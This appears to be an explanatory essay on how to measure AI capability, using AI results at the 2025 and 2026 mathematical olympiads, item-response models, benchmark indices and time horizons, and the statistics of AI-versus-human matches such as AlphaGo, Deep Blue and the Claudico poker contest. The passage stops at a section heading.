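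This is a good reply to anyone who thinks nothing happened in July 2025, but it doesn't address Burnham's claim about difficulty. It also depends on OpenAI's account of its own methods, since six mathematics problems cannot show that a model is good at anything else. Chen's view fell between the two camps. Chen was impressed by how far language models had come in a year, but found medal comparisons with people "more distracting than helpful" and was still curious about problems between the two extremes.

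### Why people and machines find different problems hard

Both the medal boundaries and the MOHS ratings measure how hard the problems are for people. If the order of difficulty were the same for AI systems, either measure would work for them too.

The 2025 paper shows how much the order of difficulty can differ between people and models. Problem 3 had a difficulty rating of 25, yet it was the only one that any public model solved consistently in MathArena's tests. None of those models solved Problem 1, the easiest on the paper, with a rating of 5. Burnham suspects that language models cannot picture the shrinking triangle that makes Problem 1 easy for people, and that the two gold-level systems had enough time to solve it with algebra instead. If they had missed Problem 1, each would have scored 28 and won silver.

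AlphaProof's 2024 results show a similar reversal. It solved Problem 6, an algebra problem that Chen rates at 40, but failed Problem 5, which Chen rates at 35. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* explains that systems of this type relied on such checking to generate training data and search through enormous numbers of possible steps. A long search can find a proof without anything a person would call an insight, and Burnham did not consider AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 very insightful.

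Problem 5 was about a snail that must cross a grid with a hidden monster in almost every row. The snail returns to the start whenever it meets a monster, and contestants had to find the fewest attempts that guarantee a crossing. The solution depends on spotting the right way to dodge. vEnhance, who graded this problem too, could often follow students' answers from their drawings alone, even when the graders couldn't read the language. A year later, Burnham gave the problem to the public version of Deep Think six times, and the model failed every time.

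Some of the mismatch arises because things that make an exam hard for people can be easier for a computer. Chen rates problems as harder if they involve long calculations or fiddly details, because students run out of time and make slips. A computer can do long routine work easily. Chen also quotes the problem-solving author Arthur Engel, who wrote that a problem can change "from impossible to trivial" if the student has met a related one in training. A language model has usually trained on far more mathematics than any student has read, so needing obscure background knowledge is less of an obstacle to it.

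Contestants' scores on a problem also depend on the other problems on the paper. In 2017 they averaged 0.042 points out of 7 on Problem 3 and 2.304 on Problem 2, though Chen rates both at 40 for difficulty. Chen thinks most students spent their time on Problem 2 and never seriously tried Problem 3, and that generous partial credit inflated the Problem 2 scores. An AI system can work on problems in parallel, as NVIDIA's 2026 entry did with all three of a day's problems. Within 100 minutes, it had found every proof it would submit.

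Human difficulty ratings are still useful on average, because problems that are harder for people tend to be harder for models. Epoch AI merged Chen's scale with another set of competition ratings and compared the result with MathArena's data. Public models solved more than 95% of problems up to level 5 on the merged scale, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved just over two-thirds of those at levels 6 and 7. But in a contest of six problems the exceptions don't average out, and each one is worth up to seven points, roughly the gap between one medal and the next in most years.

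### The 2026 paper

The 2026 paper had more of the hard problems that Burnham had missed. *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Evan Chen, 2026) gives no difficulty ratings, but the human scores are a fair guide to difficulty. The table shows four national teams' scores on each problem, out of 42 for six students, alongside NVIDIA's marks. The figures for the American team and the teams in 50th and 57th place are the IMO's, and the British figures are totals of the scores that the British Mathematical Olympiad published.

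| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2nd) | 42 | 28 | 27 | 42 | 38 | 30 |
| United Kingdom (joint 8th) | 42 | 19 | 8 | 42 | 41 | 11 |
| Team in 50th place | 39 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| Team in 57th place | 38 | 4 | 1 | 38 | 12 | 1 |
| NVIDIA's system (out of 7) | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Among the four teams, which are not a random sample, almost everyone could solve Problems 1 and 4 in 2026. Problem 5 separated strong teams from average ones, and Problems 2, 3 and 6 were hard even for the best. A student who could solve everything except the hardest problem scored 35 in 2025, while a student who could not solve any of the three hard problems in 2026 scored about 21. This difference explains why the gold boundary dropped by six points.

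Problem 2 may be another case where people and machines differ. Only two of the six British students solved it, but NVIDIA's system got full marks. It is a geometry problem with an intimidating list of angle conditions. In Chen's write-up, the conditions become statements about circles, and nearly all the remaining steps apply one standard theorem. AI systems had already done that kind of work the year before.

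Problem 3 was hard for both. Two players mark cuts on a stick and then take turns claiming pieces, and contestants had to find the largest share the first player can guarantee when each player may make up to n marks. The answer is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), which the first player gets by dividing the stick in the ratio 1:2:4 and so on. Chen warns of a tempting wrong approach, in which the second player repeatedly cuts one of the two longest pieces, and gives a five-piece stick on which every version of it fails. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* describes later runs using two sets of software, in which models below the frontier failed Problem 3 in all eighteen attempts, while Claude Fable 5 solved the whole paper with both sets.

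A perfect score in 2026 is stronger evidence of ability than the seven-point gain over the 2025 result suggests. The system must have solved three problems that defeated most medal-winning students, including one that weaker models consistently failed. That puts its ability well above "medium", at least for problems like these. The exam can't show how far above, because the system solved every problem on it. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. For the same reason, the exam can't be used to rank the systems from RedNote, Huawei and Anthropic that all got full marks.

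The medal is even less informative, because RedNote's score of 42 and NVIDIA's 30 both count as gold. The entire 12-point difference came from Problems 3 and 6.

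## How do item-response models separate ability from difficulty?

NVIDIA's 30 points at the 2026 olympiad and the 35 points that OpenAI and Google each scored in 2025 came from exams of different difficulty, so the totals alone don't show which system was better. An item-response model adjusts for this by giving every solver an ability and every item a difficulty, both on the same scale, and finding the values that best explain who solved what. Exam designers have used such models for decades, and AI researchers now use them on language models. Item-response models also show how much a given exam can reveal about a solver's ability.

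### The Rasch model

The simplest version, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, makes the chance of success depend only on the gap between ability (θ) and difficulty (b):

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A solver whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 88% if it is two units higher, and 95% if it is three. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted chances unchanged. Analysts therefore choose a zero point, such as the average contestant's ability.

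The formula is useful beyond exams. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve, with the opponent's strength in place of difficulty, and *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies it to language models that grade students' answers.

Among contestants who solved exactly one of two problems, A and B, the odds that a given contestant solved A rather than B are exp(b_B − b_A) under the formula, whatever the contestant's ability. Ability affects how likely a contestant is to solve both problems or neither, but it doesn't affect these odds. If 90 contestants solve only A and 10 solve only B, then B is harder by the logarithm of 9, or about 2.2 units, however good the contestants are. Difficulty cancels in the same way when two solvers are compared, so the items that only one of them solves show the difference in their ability. This is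 why the comparison of OpenAI's system with Gemini at the 2025 programming finals depended on two problems.

Some items separate strong solvers from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model allows for this by multiplying the gap by a discrimination value, a:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an index of AI capability that treats whole benchmarks as items. In one example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 points on the index for ARC-AGI and about 35 for WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of ability.

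Olympiad marks run from 0 to 7, so a pass-or-fail model ignores partial credit. A graded model gives each extra point its own difficulty d_k, so that a contestant of ability θ has odds of exp(θ − d_k) of getting k points rather than k − 1. Estimating seven difficulties per problem takes a lot of data. *IRT modeling*, a University of Tartu course exercise, simplifies this by treating each mark as seven separate attempts to earn one point, all with the same chance of success. It uses MathArena's results for six AI models on the 2026 US national olympiad.

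Counting each mark as seven independent results is easy to program, but graders give most solutions nearly full marks or nearly none. On the page for one national team at the 2025 olympiad, the IMO lists 36 marks, of which 15 are sevens, 10 are zeros and only two fall between 3 and 5. If the marks were pass or fail, the shortcut would also make the standard error of an ability estimate 2.6 times too small.

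### How much one item can reveal

We learn little about a solver's ability from a result everyone expected, such as a strong solver's success on a very easy problem or a failure on an impossible one. Statisticians call the amount an item can reveal about ability its information. In the Rasch model, this equals p(1 − p), where p is the solver's chance of success, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half.

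An item's information drops quickly as its difficulty moves away from the solver's ability in either direction. It is 0.20 when the two differ by one unit, 0.10 at two units, 0.05 at three and less than 0.01 at five. About 38 items that are five units too easy or too hard provide as much information as one item at the solver's level.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) gives the information from an item with discrimination a as a²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This peaks at a²/4. Doubling the discrimination makes a well-matched item as informative as four items with the original discrimination. It makes a badly matched item less informative than before, because the chance of success moves closer to 0 or 1.

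If the results on different items are independent, the total information is the sum of the information from each item. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of that total.

### Five out of six on two different papers

Suppose an exam paper has six problems with difficulties −3, −1, 0, −2, −2 and 5. The numbers are invented, but they roughly follow the MOHS ratings of the 2025 olympiad. A second paper has a more usual spread of −3, 0, 2, −2, 1 and 3. A system solves every problem except the hardest on each paper.

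At the best-fitting ability, the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number, so the six chances of success must add up to five. This happens at an ability of 2.8 on the lopsided paper and 2.9 on the spread paper. The table shows each problem's chance of being solved, and the information it provides, at those abilities. The totals use unrounded figures.

| Problem | Lopsided: difficulty | Chance | Information | Spread: difficulty | Chance | Information |
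|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 99.7% | 0.003 | −3 | 99.7% | 0.003 |
| 2 | −1 | 97.8% | 0.022 | 0 | 94.8% | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0 | 94.2% | 0.054 | 2 | 71.3% | 0.205 |
| 4 | −2 | 99.2% | 0.008 | −2 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 5 | −2 | 99.2% | 0.008 | 1 | 87.1% | 0.112 |
| 6 | 5 | 9.9% | 0.089 | 3 | 47.8% | 0.249 |
| Total | | 5.0 solved | 0.185 | | 5.0 solved | 0.625 |

The standard error is 1/√0.185, or about 2.3, on the lopsided paper and 1/√0.625, or about 1.3, on the spread one. The two papers give the same score and nearly the same ability estimate, but the spread paper provides more than three times as much information. Almost half of the lopsided paper's information comes from the one problem that the system failed.

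To reduce the standard error to 0.5, an examiner would need about 130 problems with the lopsided mix of difficulties, 38 with the spread mix, or 16 that all matched the system's ability.

These standard errors are rough because the formula assumes that the likelihood curve, which shows how probable the results are at each possible ability, is close to a symmetrical bell. With six items, the curve doesn't have that shape. On the lopsided paper, the chance of exactly these results is 81% at an ability of 2.8, 56% at 1 and 49% at 5. The curve is nearly flat across the gap between the fifth and sixth problems, then falls off. The spread paper's curve has a clearer peak of 30%, with 8% at an ability of 1 and 11% at 5.

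An interval taken from the curve includes every ability at which the results are at least 15% as probable as they are at the peak. The Bayesian interval in the next table uses a bell-curve prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3, so about 95% of the prior's weight lies between −6 and 6.

| Method for the 95% interval | Lopsided paper | Spread paper |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | −1.8 to 7.4 | 0.4 to 5.4 |
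| Likelihood curve | −0.6 to 7.0 | 0.6 to 6.0 |
| Bayesian, with the prior above | −0.6 to 5.4 | 0.4 to 5.2 |

The standard error somewhat overstates the lopsided paper's imprecision. Its interval includes an ability of −1.8, at which these results would have only a 1% chance. The lopsided paper's interval is about 1.4 times as wide as the spread paper's when based on the likelihood curve, compared with 1.8 times when based on the standard error. Both papers are still imprecise, because any ability from 1 to 5 is plausible on either. A system with an ability of 1 would have a 50% chance of solving a problem that a system with an ability of 5 would solve 98% of the time.

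The calculation supports a milder version of Epoch AI's complaint about the 2025 olympiad. The exam measured systems at that level poorly, but one with a better spread of problem difficulties would still have left a wide range of plausible abilities.

### When a system solves everything

If a system solves all six problems, the likelihood curve has no peak. A higher assumed ability always makes success on every problem more probable, so the best-fitting ability is infinite. This ceiling effect applies equally to the five students with perfect scores in 2025 and the AI systems with perfect scores in 2026.

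A perfect score does set a lower limit on the estimate of ability. A system with an ability of 1.65 would solve all six problems on the lopsided paper only 2.5% of the time, so lower abilities are hard to believe.

A finite estimate requires a prior, and the result depends heavily on which prior is chosen. With the same bell curve as before, a perfect score on the lopsided paper gives an average ability of 5.0 and a 95% interval from 1.5 to 8.7. Doubling the prior's standard deviation to 6 raises the average to 7.9 and shifts the interval to between 2.8 and about 15. The contest result determines the lower end of these intervals, but most of the upper end comes from the analyst's choice of prior. A headline figure for the ability of a system that scored 42 out of 42 would therefore mainly reflect the analyst's assumptions.

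Repeating the same problems doesn't remove the ceiling effect. Anthropic's 24 accepted solutions from 24 attempts in 2026 raise the lower limit on the system's estimated ability, but the best-fitting estimate is still infinite. Only harder problems, including some that the system fails, can provide an upper limit.

### Where the difficulties come from

The worked example took the difficulties as known. In practice they have to be estimated from other solvers' results, and an olympiad has hundreds of contestants. In 2025, 6 of the 630 contestants got full marks on Problem 6, a ratio of 104 failures to every success. The natural logarithm of 104, about 4.6, is a first estimate of how far the problem's difficulty lay above the average contestant's ability. The true gap was probably larger, because the six who solved it were presumably among the best in the field, and an average contestant's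 chance would have been below 1%.

Even with 630 contestants, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.4, because only six of them solved the problem. For a problem that half the contestants solve, the standard error would be 0.08. A full analysis estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, adjusting each set to fit the other until neither changes.

Far fewer AI systems than students are available to test. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulties estimated from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those estimated from large human samples. It proposes using more of each model's output. For some models, researchers can see the probability assigned to the correct option on a multiple-choice question, and they can fit these probabilities alongside ordinary right-or-wrong results.

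If nobody solves an item, its best-fitting difficulty is infinite, just as the best-fitting ability of a solver who never fails is infinite. Hofmann and colleagues point out that their method in effect gives all such items the same maximum difficulty. A new model that outperforms all earlier ones will quickly reach those items, and the old calibration doesn't show which are harder. Frontier systems reach this point regularly, so the difficulties need updating with each generation.

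### Linking papers from different years

Difficulties from two contests are on different scales, because each scale's zero depends on who competed. If the 2026 contestants were stronger than the 2025 contestants, a problem of difficulty 2 in 2026 was harder than one of difficulty 2 in 2025. Solvers who took both contests can connect the scales. If their abilities average 1.0 on one scale and 0.4 on the other, adding 0.6 to every value on the second scale converts it to the first.

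Many students compete at the IMO more than once, but they train for another year in between, so they are imperfect links between different years' problems. An AI model with fixed weights doesn't change between contests. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports results for more than 50 models that could serve as such links, tested on seven competitions with 162 problems in total, usually with four attempts per problem.

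Their results also show how uncertain a link can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.5% on HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT, and 58.1% on CMIMC, its counterpart at Carnegie Mellon. GPT-5 scored 88.3% and 90.0%. Converted crudely to the Rasch scale, Gemini's scores make CMIMC 1.2 units harder than HMMT, while GPT-5's make it 0.2 units easier. With only 30 problems in one contest and 40 in the other, chance could explain much of the disagreement.

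GPT-5 also came out after both contests, so its training data may have included the problems. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of such contamination in an older contest, the 2024 edition of the US qualifying exam AIME. A contaminated link scores higher on the earlier of the two contests than its ability warrants, which makes the later one look harder by comparison. A new system's results on the later contest then convert to too high an ability on the earlier contest's scale, and progress looks faster than it was. Models released before either contest are the safest links, but they are also the weakest, and they may fail all the hard problems that matter most for linking olympiads.

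When too few results link two sets of data, their scores can end up on effectively separate scales. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation, Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. So few results connect the internal and public data that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

### Patterns that the model cannot explain

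In the Rasch model, the ability estimate depends only on how many items a solver gets right. Two systems that each solved five of the six problems on the lopsided paper would both get 2.8, even if one missed the hardest problem and the other missed the easiest. But the model predicts that 98.9% of solvers with that score will miss the hardest problem and only about 1 in 3,000 will miss the easiest. When a solver misses only the easiest problem, the most likely explanation is that the difficulties are wrong for that solver, in which case the estimate of 2.8 means little.

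People also sometimes score better on a harder problem than on easier ones. The IMO's team page shows that a contestant who placed 187th in 2025 got full marks on Problem 3, which Chen rated the hardest of the first five, but only 4 points on Problem 1 and 1 point on Problem 5. One such result could come from a slip or a lucky idea. When many solvers of the same type share the pattern, as public AI models did by solving Problem 3 and failing Problem 1, the difficulty scale doesn't fit them. Analysts check for this by estimating the difficulties separately for people and machines and comparing the two lists.

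*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, found that a single scale cannot capture how people and AI models differ. Most people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score close to chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while many AI models do the opposite. The Lab therefore gave each solver four abilities instead of one, which it labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and legacy question answering. The four-ability version predicted scores withheld from fitting far better than the one-dimensional version.

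The average solver had only about six scores, the same number as an olympiad paper provides, which was too few to estimate four abilities without further assumptions. The Lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even then, the ten runs settled on two different answers. Six put the best models above the average person on fluid intelligence, and four put them below. Six olympiad problems are also too few to support separate estimates of a system's skill in algebra, geometry, combinatorics and number theory, though those skills may well differ.

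The model also treats results as independent once ability and difficulty are known, but results on problems in the same field may be linked. A system that is weak in combinatorics, for example, may miss two combinatorics problems for the same reason. The paper then contains less information than the formula assumes. If Problems 3 and 6 on the spread paper always had the same outcome, they would be closer to one item than two, and the standard error of 1.3 would be too small.

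Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured a similar effect in software tasks that AI systems had attempted several times each. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Systems tend to succeed or fail consistently on a particular task, which supports Miller's warning against treating repeated answers as independent evidence.

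### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, built by Epoch AI, is the broadest application of item-response models to AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original method. It uses the two-parameter formula but treats a whole benchmark as an item and a model's percentage score as the result. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models tested on several benchmarks linked those benchmarks, as repeat contestants would link olympiads.

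The single ability estimate predicted scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also correlated with the length of software task that a model can complete (R² = 0.85), a measure not used in the fit.

Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A separate analysis by Burnham found a second dimension, which he nicknamed "Claudiness", that reflected this pattern of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general one.

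Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, but this finding needs caution. When they ran the same detector on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and adopted a Bayesian method that gives each model a 90% interval. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about a model's ability, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, which would exclude a system known only for solving every problem it was set.

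In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the index's intervals, as they do with IQ, so a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as one from 85 to 100. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear and says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it.

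Lewis is right about the mathematics. If we stretched part of the ability scale and bent the success curves to match, the result would fit the same data equally well. The order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them. The objection applies most strongly to claims that progress is speeding up, because they compare distances on different parts of the scale.

### Tests that adapt to the solver

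If most of the information comes from items near the solver's level, an examiner can save effort by choosing those items as the test goes on. Computerized exams for people have worked this way for decades. The computer starts with an estimate of ability, picks the item that is most informative at that estimate, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats. A correct answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong one to an easier item.

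Hofmann and colleagues applied this to language models under the name Fluid Benchmarking. They estimated difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, then tested six other models at many points during training. To judge accuracy, they checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same capability. With ten random questions and ordinary percentage scores, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Replacing the percentages with ability estimates reduced the error to 14.1 places, and choosing the questions adaptively reduced it to 10.1.

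The benefit shrinks as tests grow. With 500 questions, the error was 9.1 places for the ordinary method and 8.3 for the adaptive one. Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

These experiments used models that are small by current standards and needed a large bank of questions with known difficulties. Others have since adopted the idea. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), for example, uses it to shorten safety tests. An olympiad cannot adapt its questions to each contestant, because everyone has to sit the same six problems. An examiner free to choose the problems would have stopped giving the 2025 systems easy ones after one or two successes and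 spent the rest of the session on problems rated between 30 and 45.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ties the scale to something more familiar. Instead of estimating each task's difficulty from the results, it uses the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) acknowledges the debt to item-response theory. For each AI system, METR fits the formula

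log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the human time, α reflects the system's ability and β shows how fast its success falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the length at which p is one half, which is 2 to the power α/β. GPT-4's horizon, for example, is about 4 minutes. METR's first analysis found that the horizon of the best systems was doubling every seven months.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 systems. About four software engineers had typically attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded, but for 29% of the tasks it had to use an expert's value. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going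 from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows them as equal jumps. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than the baseline on all twelve of their measures, with most of the gain coming from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

The correction has little effect on the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian almost exactly reproduced METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996) by plotting rescaled abilities from a plain Rasch model. METR's chart is a good record of which systems are more capable and by how much on the Rasch scale, but its labels in minutes and hours are less reliable.

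The time people need for a task is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that some simple spatial tasks are quick for people but hard for AI, while other tasks would take people extremely long and AI very little time. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by METR that found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks.

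A similar scale for olympiad problems could use MOHS ratings in place of human time. Analysts would fit a model to AI results from many contests and report the rating at which a system solves half the problems. That rating would be easier to interpret than a medal and comparable from year to year, provided that problems with higher ratings are also harder for AI. To check this, Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each problem's estimated difficulty for AI against its human rating and looking for flat stretches and outliers. The IMO has only six new problems a year, so it would take a long time to supply enough data on its own.

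## What does a match of a few games establish?

On its own, AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 was weak evidence that AlphaGo was the better player. If two players are equally strong, a given player will win at least four of five games 19% of the time. People were still right to conclude that Go programs had caught up with the best professionals, but much of the evidence came from outside the match. In poker, where luck matters more, people could still dispute who had won even after a program played 80,000 hands against professionals.

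### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess. It predicts a player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's rating lead over the opponent. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. This is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of a problem, and one unit on the Rasch scale equals about 174 Elo points.

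After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that the rating body chooses. If K is 20, beating an equal opponent earns 10 points, and beating someone rated 400 points lower earns less than 2. An established rating therefore combines evidence from many games against many opponents, whereas a match gives only a few games against one opponent.

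### Go and chess matches compared

AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 4, or about 240 Elo points. The exact 95% interval for its chance of winning a game runs from 28% to 99.5%, which is equivalent to anywhere from 160 Elo points behind Lee to 920 points ahead. With a uniform prior on its chance of winning a game, the probability that AlphaGo was the stronger player is 89%.

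A 4–1 score is also only modest evidence that AlphaGo was stronger, since it is just 2.6 times as probable if AlphaGo had an 80% chance of winning each game as it is if the players were equal. If AlphaGo did have that 80% chance, which corresponds to a lead of 240 Elo points, a match would need about 20 games to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Detecting a lead of 100 points with the same reliability would take about 100 games.

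The table applies the same calculations to other matches. Its third column gives the chance that a player exactly as strong as the opponent would do at least as well as the machine did.

| Match | Machine's result | Chance if equal | Estimated Elo lead | 95% interval for the lead | Probability machine was stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue v Kasparov, 1997 | 2 wins, 1 loss, 3 draws | 50% | 60 | −140 to 310 (rough) | 69% |
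| AlphaGo v Fan Hui, 2015 | 5–0 | 3% | No upper limit | −15 upwards | 98% |
| AlphaGo v Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4–1 | 19% | 240 | −160 to 920 | 89% |
| AlphaGo Master online, 2016–17 | 60–0 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁷ | No upper limit | 480 upwards | Nearly 100% |
| AlphaGo Master v Ke Jie, 2017 | 3–0 | 12.5% | No upper limit | −155 upwards | 94% |

Even a 5–0 win can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, that the two players are equally strong. AlphaGo's 3–0 win over Ke Jie is weaker statistical evidence than its 5–0 win over Fan Hui, though Ke was a far stronger opponent. AlphaGo won the first game against Ke by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but it chose moves to maximise its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so the score doesn't show that the game was close.

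Deep Blue's win in 1997 is the weakest result in the table. Draws give little evidence about which side is better, so the comparison depends on three decisive games, of which Deep Blue won two. A player facing an equal opponent would win at least two of three decisive games half the time. Kasparov also resigned the second game in a position that analysts later thought he could have drawn. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have finished 3–3. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of the machine 4–2 in 1996, and IBM retired Deep Blue after the rematch, so the two could not play more games to settle which was stronger.

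### What made the Go verdict firmer

DeepMind had more evidence about AlphaGo than the five games in Seoul. The version that beat Fan Hui had already won all but one of about 500 games against other Go programs. Ratings that DeepMind published later put that version at 3,144 and the version that played Lee at 3,739. A 595-point lead implies that the newer version would beat the older one about 97% of the time.

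These ratings are an uncertain guide to AlphaGo's strength against people because they relied heavily on games between programs, including versions of AlphaGo itself. An improvement that helps against similar programs may help less against people. Still, the ratings did show that the 5–0 result against a weaker professional understated AlphaGo's strength five months later.

The later results were stronger evidence. From December 2016 to January 2017, a new version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 straight online games against professionals. The games were fast, which probably favoured the machine, but they involved many opponents, so one player's bad week or unsuitable style could not explain the score. By then there was little doubt that AlphaGo was stronger than top professionals in ordinary play.

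The 60 wins don't establish how strong the March 2016 version was. DeepMind rated Master at 4,858, about 1,120 points above the version that had played Lee. The online games put Master at least 480 points ahead of its opponents, so the March version could have been 640 points behind them. The later games confirmed that the method worked and that progress continued. The best evidence about the program that beat Lee is still the match itself, together with the internal ratings.

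### Games against one opponent are not independent

The calculations so far treat each game as an independent trial with the same chance of success. In a real match, human players get tired, lose confidence and prepare for the opponent they have just seen. A person may discover a program's weakness in one game and try to exploit it in the next, and a program that doesn't change between games may repeat its mistake.

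Because of this dependence, a match usually contains less information than its number of games suggests. If the results of any two games have a correlation of 0.25, five games give as much information as 2.5 independent ones (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.25)), and the interval should be wider than the one in the table. Five games are too few to estimate the correlation, so the correct width can't be calculated from the match.

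A match against one person also can't show whether a program is strong in general or just well suited to that opponent. Beating Lee was a demanding test, but his style was only one of many that a Go program might face. One game against each of five professionals would be better evidence of how a machine compares with professionals as a group than five games against one of them.

### Claudico and the "statistical tie"

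In April and May 2015, a Carnegie Mellon University program called Claudico played 80,000 hands of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. It played 20,000 hands against each of four opponents, who were among the best specialists in the world. The university's own announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), reports that Bjorn Li finished 529,033 chips ahead of Claudico, Doug Polk 213,671 ahead and Dong Kim 70,491 ahead, while Jason Les finished 80,482 behind. Together the humans won by 732,713 chips.

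The university called this a statistical tie because the lead was not statistically significant. Tuomas Sandholm, who led Claudico's development, called the tie "a tremendous achievement". Science News' *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game* also reported a draw, but Card Player's *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World's Top Bot* reported a human victory.

*My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) gives a less flattering account than the university's, even though Ganzfried helped build Claudico. The humans won 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet, worth 100 chips in this match). Ganzfried called this "a relatively decisive win for the humans", significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

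Those two facts imply that the lead was between 1.64 and 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error was about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. The 95% interval therefore ran from a Claudico lead of at most 2 big blinds to a human lead of 18 to 20. That range barely includes a tie, and it also includes human leads twice as large as the one observed. With a flat prior on the margin, the probability that the humans were stronger is between 95% and 97.5%. Few people called AlphaGo's 4–1 win a tie, though the corresponding probability for AlphaGo was lower, at 89%.

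A non-significant result doesn't show that the players were equal. Showing that would require a narrow confidence interval around zero. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) notes that professionals consider a margin of more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands to be huge, and describes the result as on the edge of statistical significance. Sandholm was entitled to say that the match had not proved Claudico inferior, but "tie" was a misleading word for the result.

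Human poker players settle challenges with matches that have an even larger margin of error than the 2015 Claudico match, and so give much weaker evidence. Ganzfried mentions that Kim had beaten another specialist by 13.87 big blinds per 100 hands over 15,000 hands. If luck affected each hand as much as it did in the Claudico match, that lead would be only 1.1 to 1.3 standard errors.

Claudico also changed during the match. Midway through, its developers removed its very large bets from one part of the program because they thought it was bluffing with the wrong hands. Kim later told Ganzfried that Claudico had been making a profit on those bets. Crowe (2015), in *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI*, reported that the humans led by 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands. That is a win rate of 14.9 big blinds per 100 hands, compared with 2.8 for the rest of the match. Claudico may have improved, but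 the difference of about 12 has a standard error of about 10, so luck could easily explain it.

### Duplicate deals and the Libratus match

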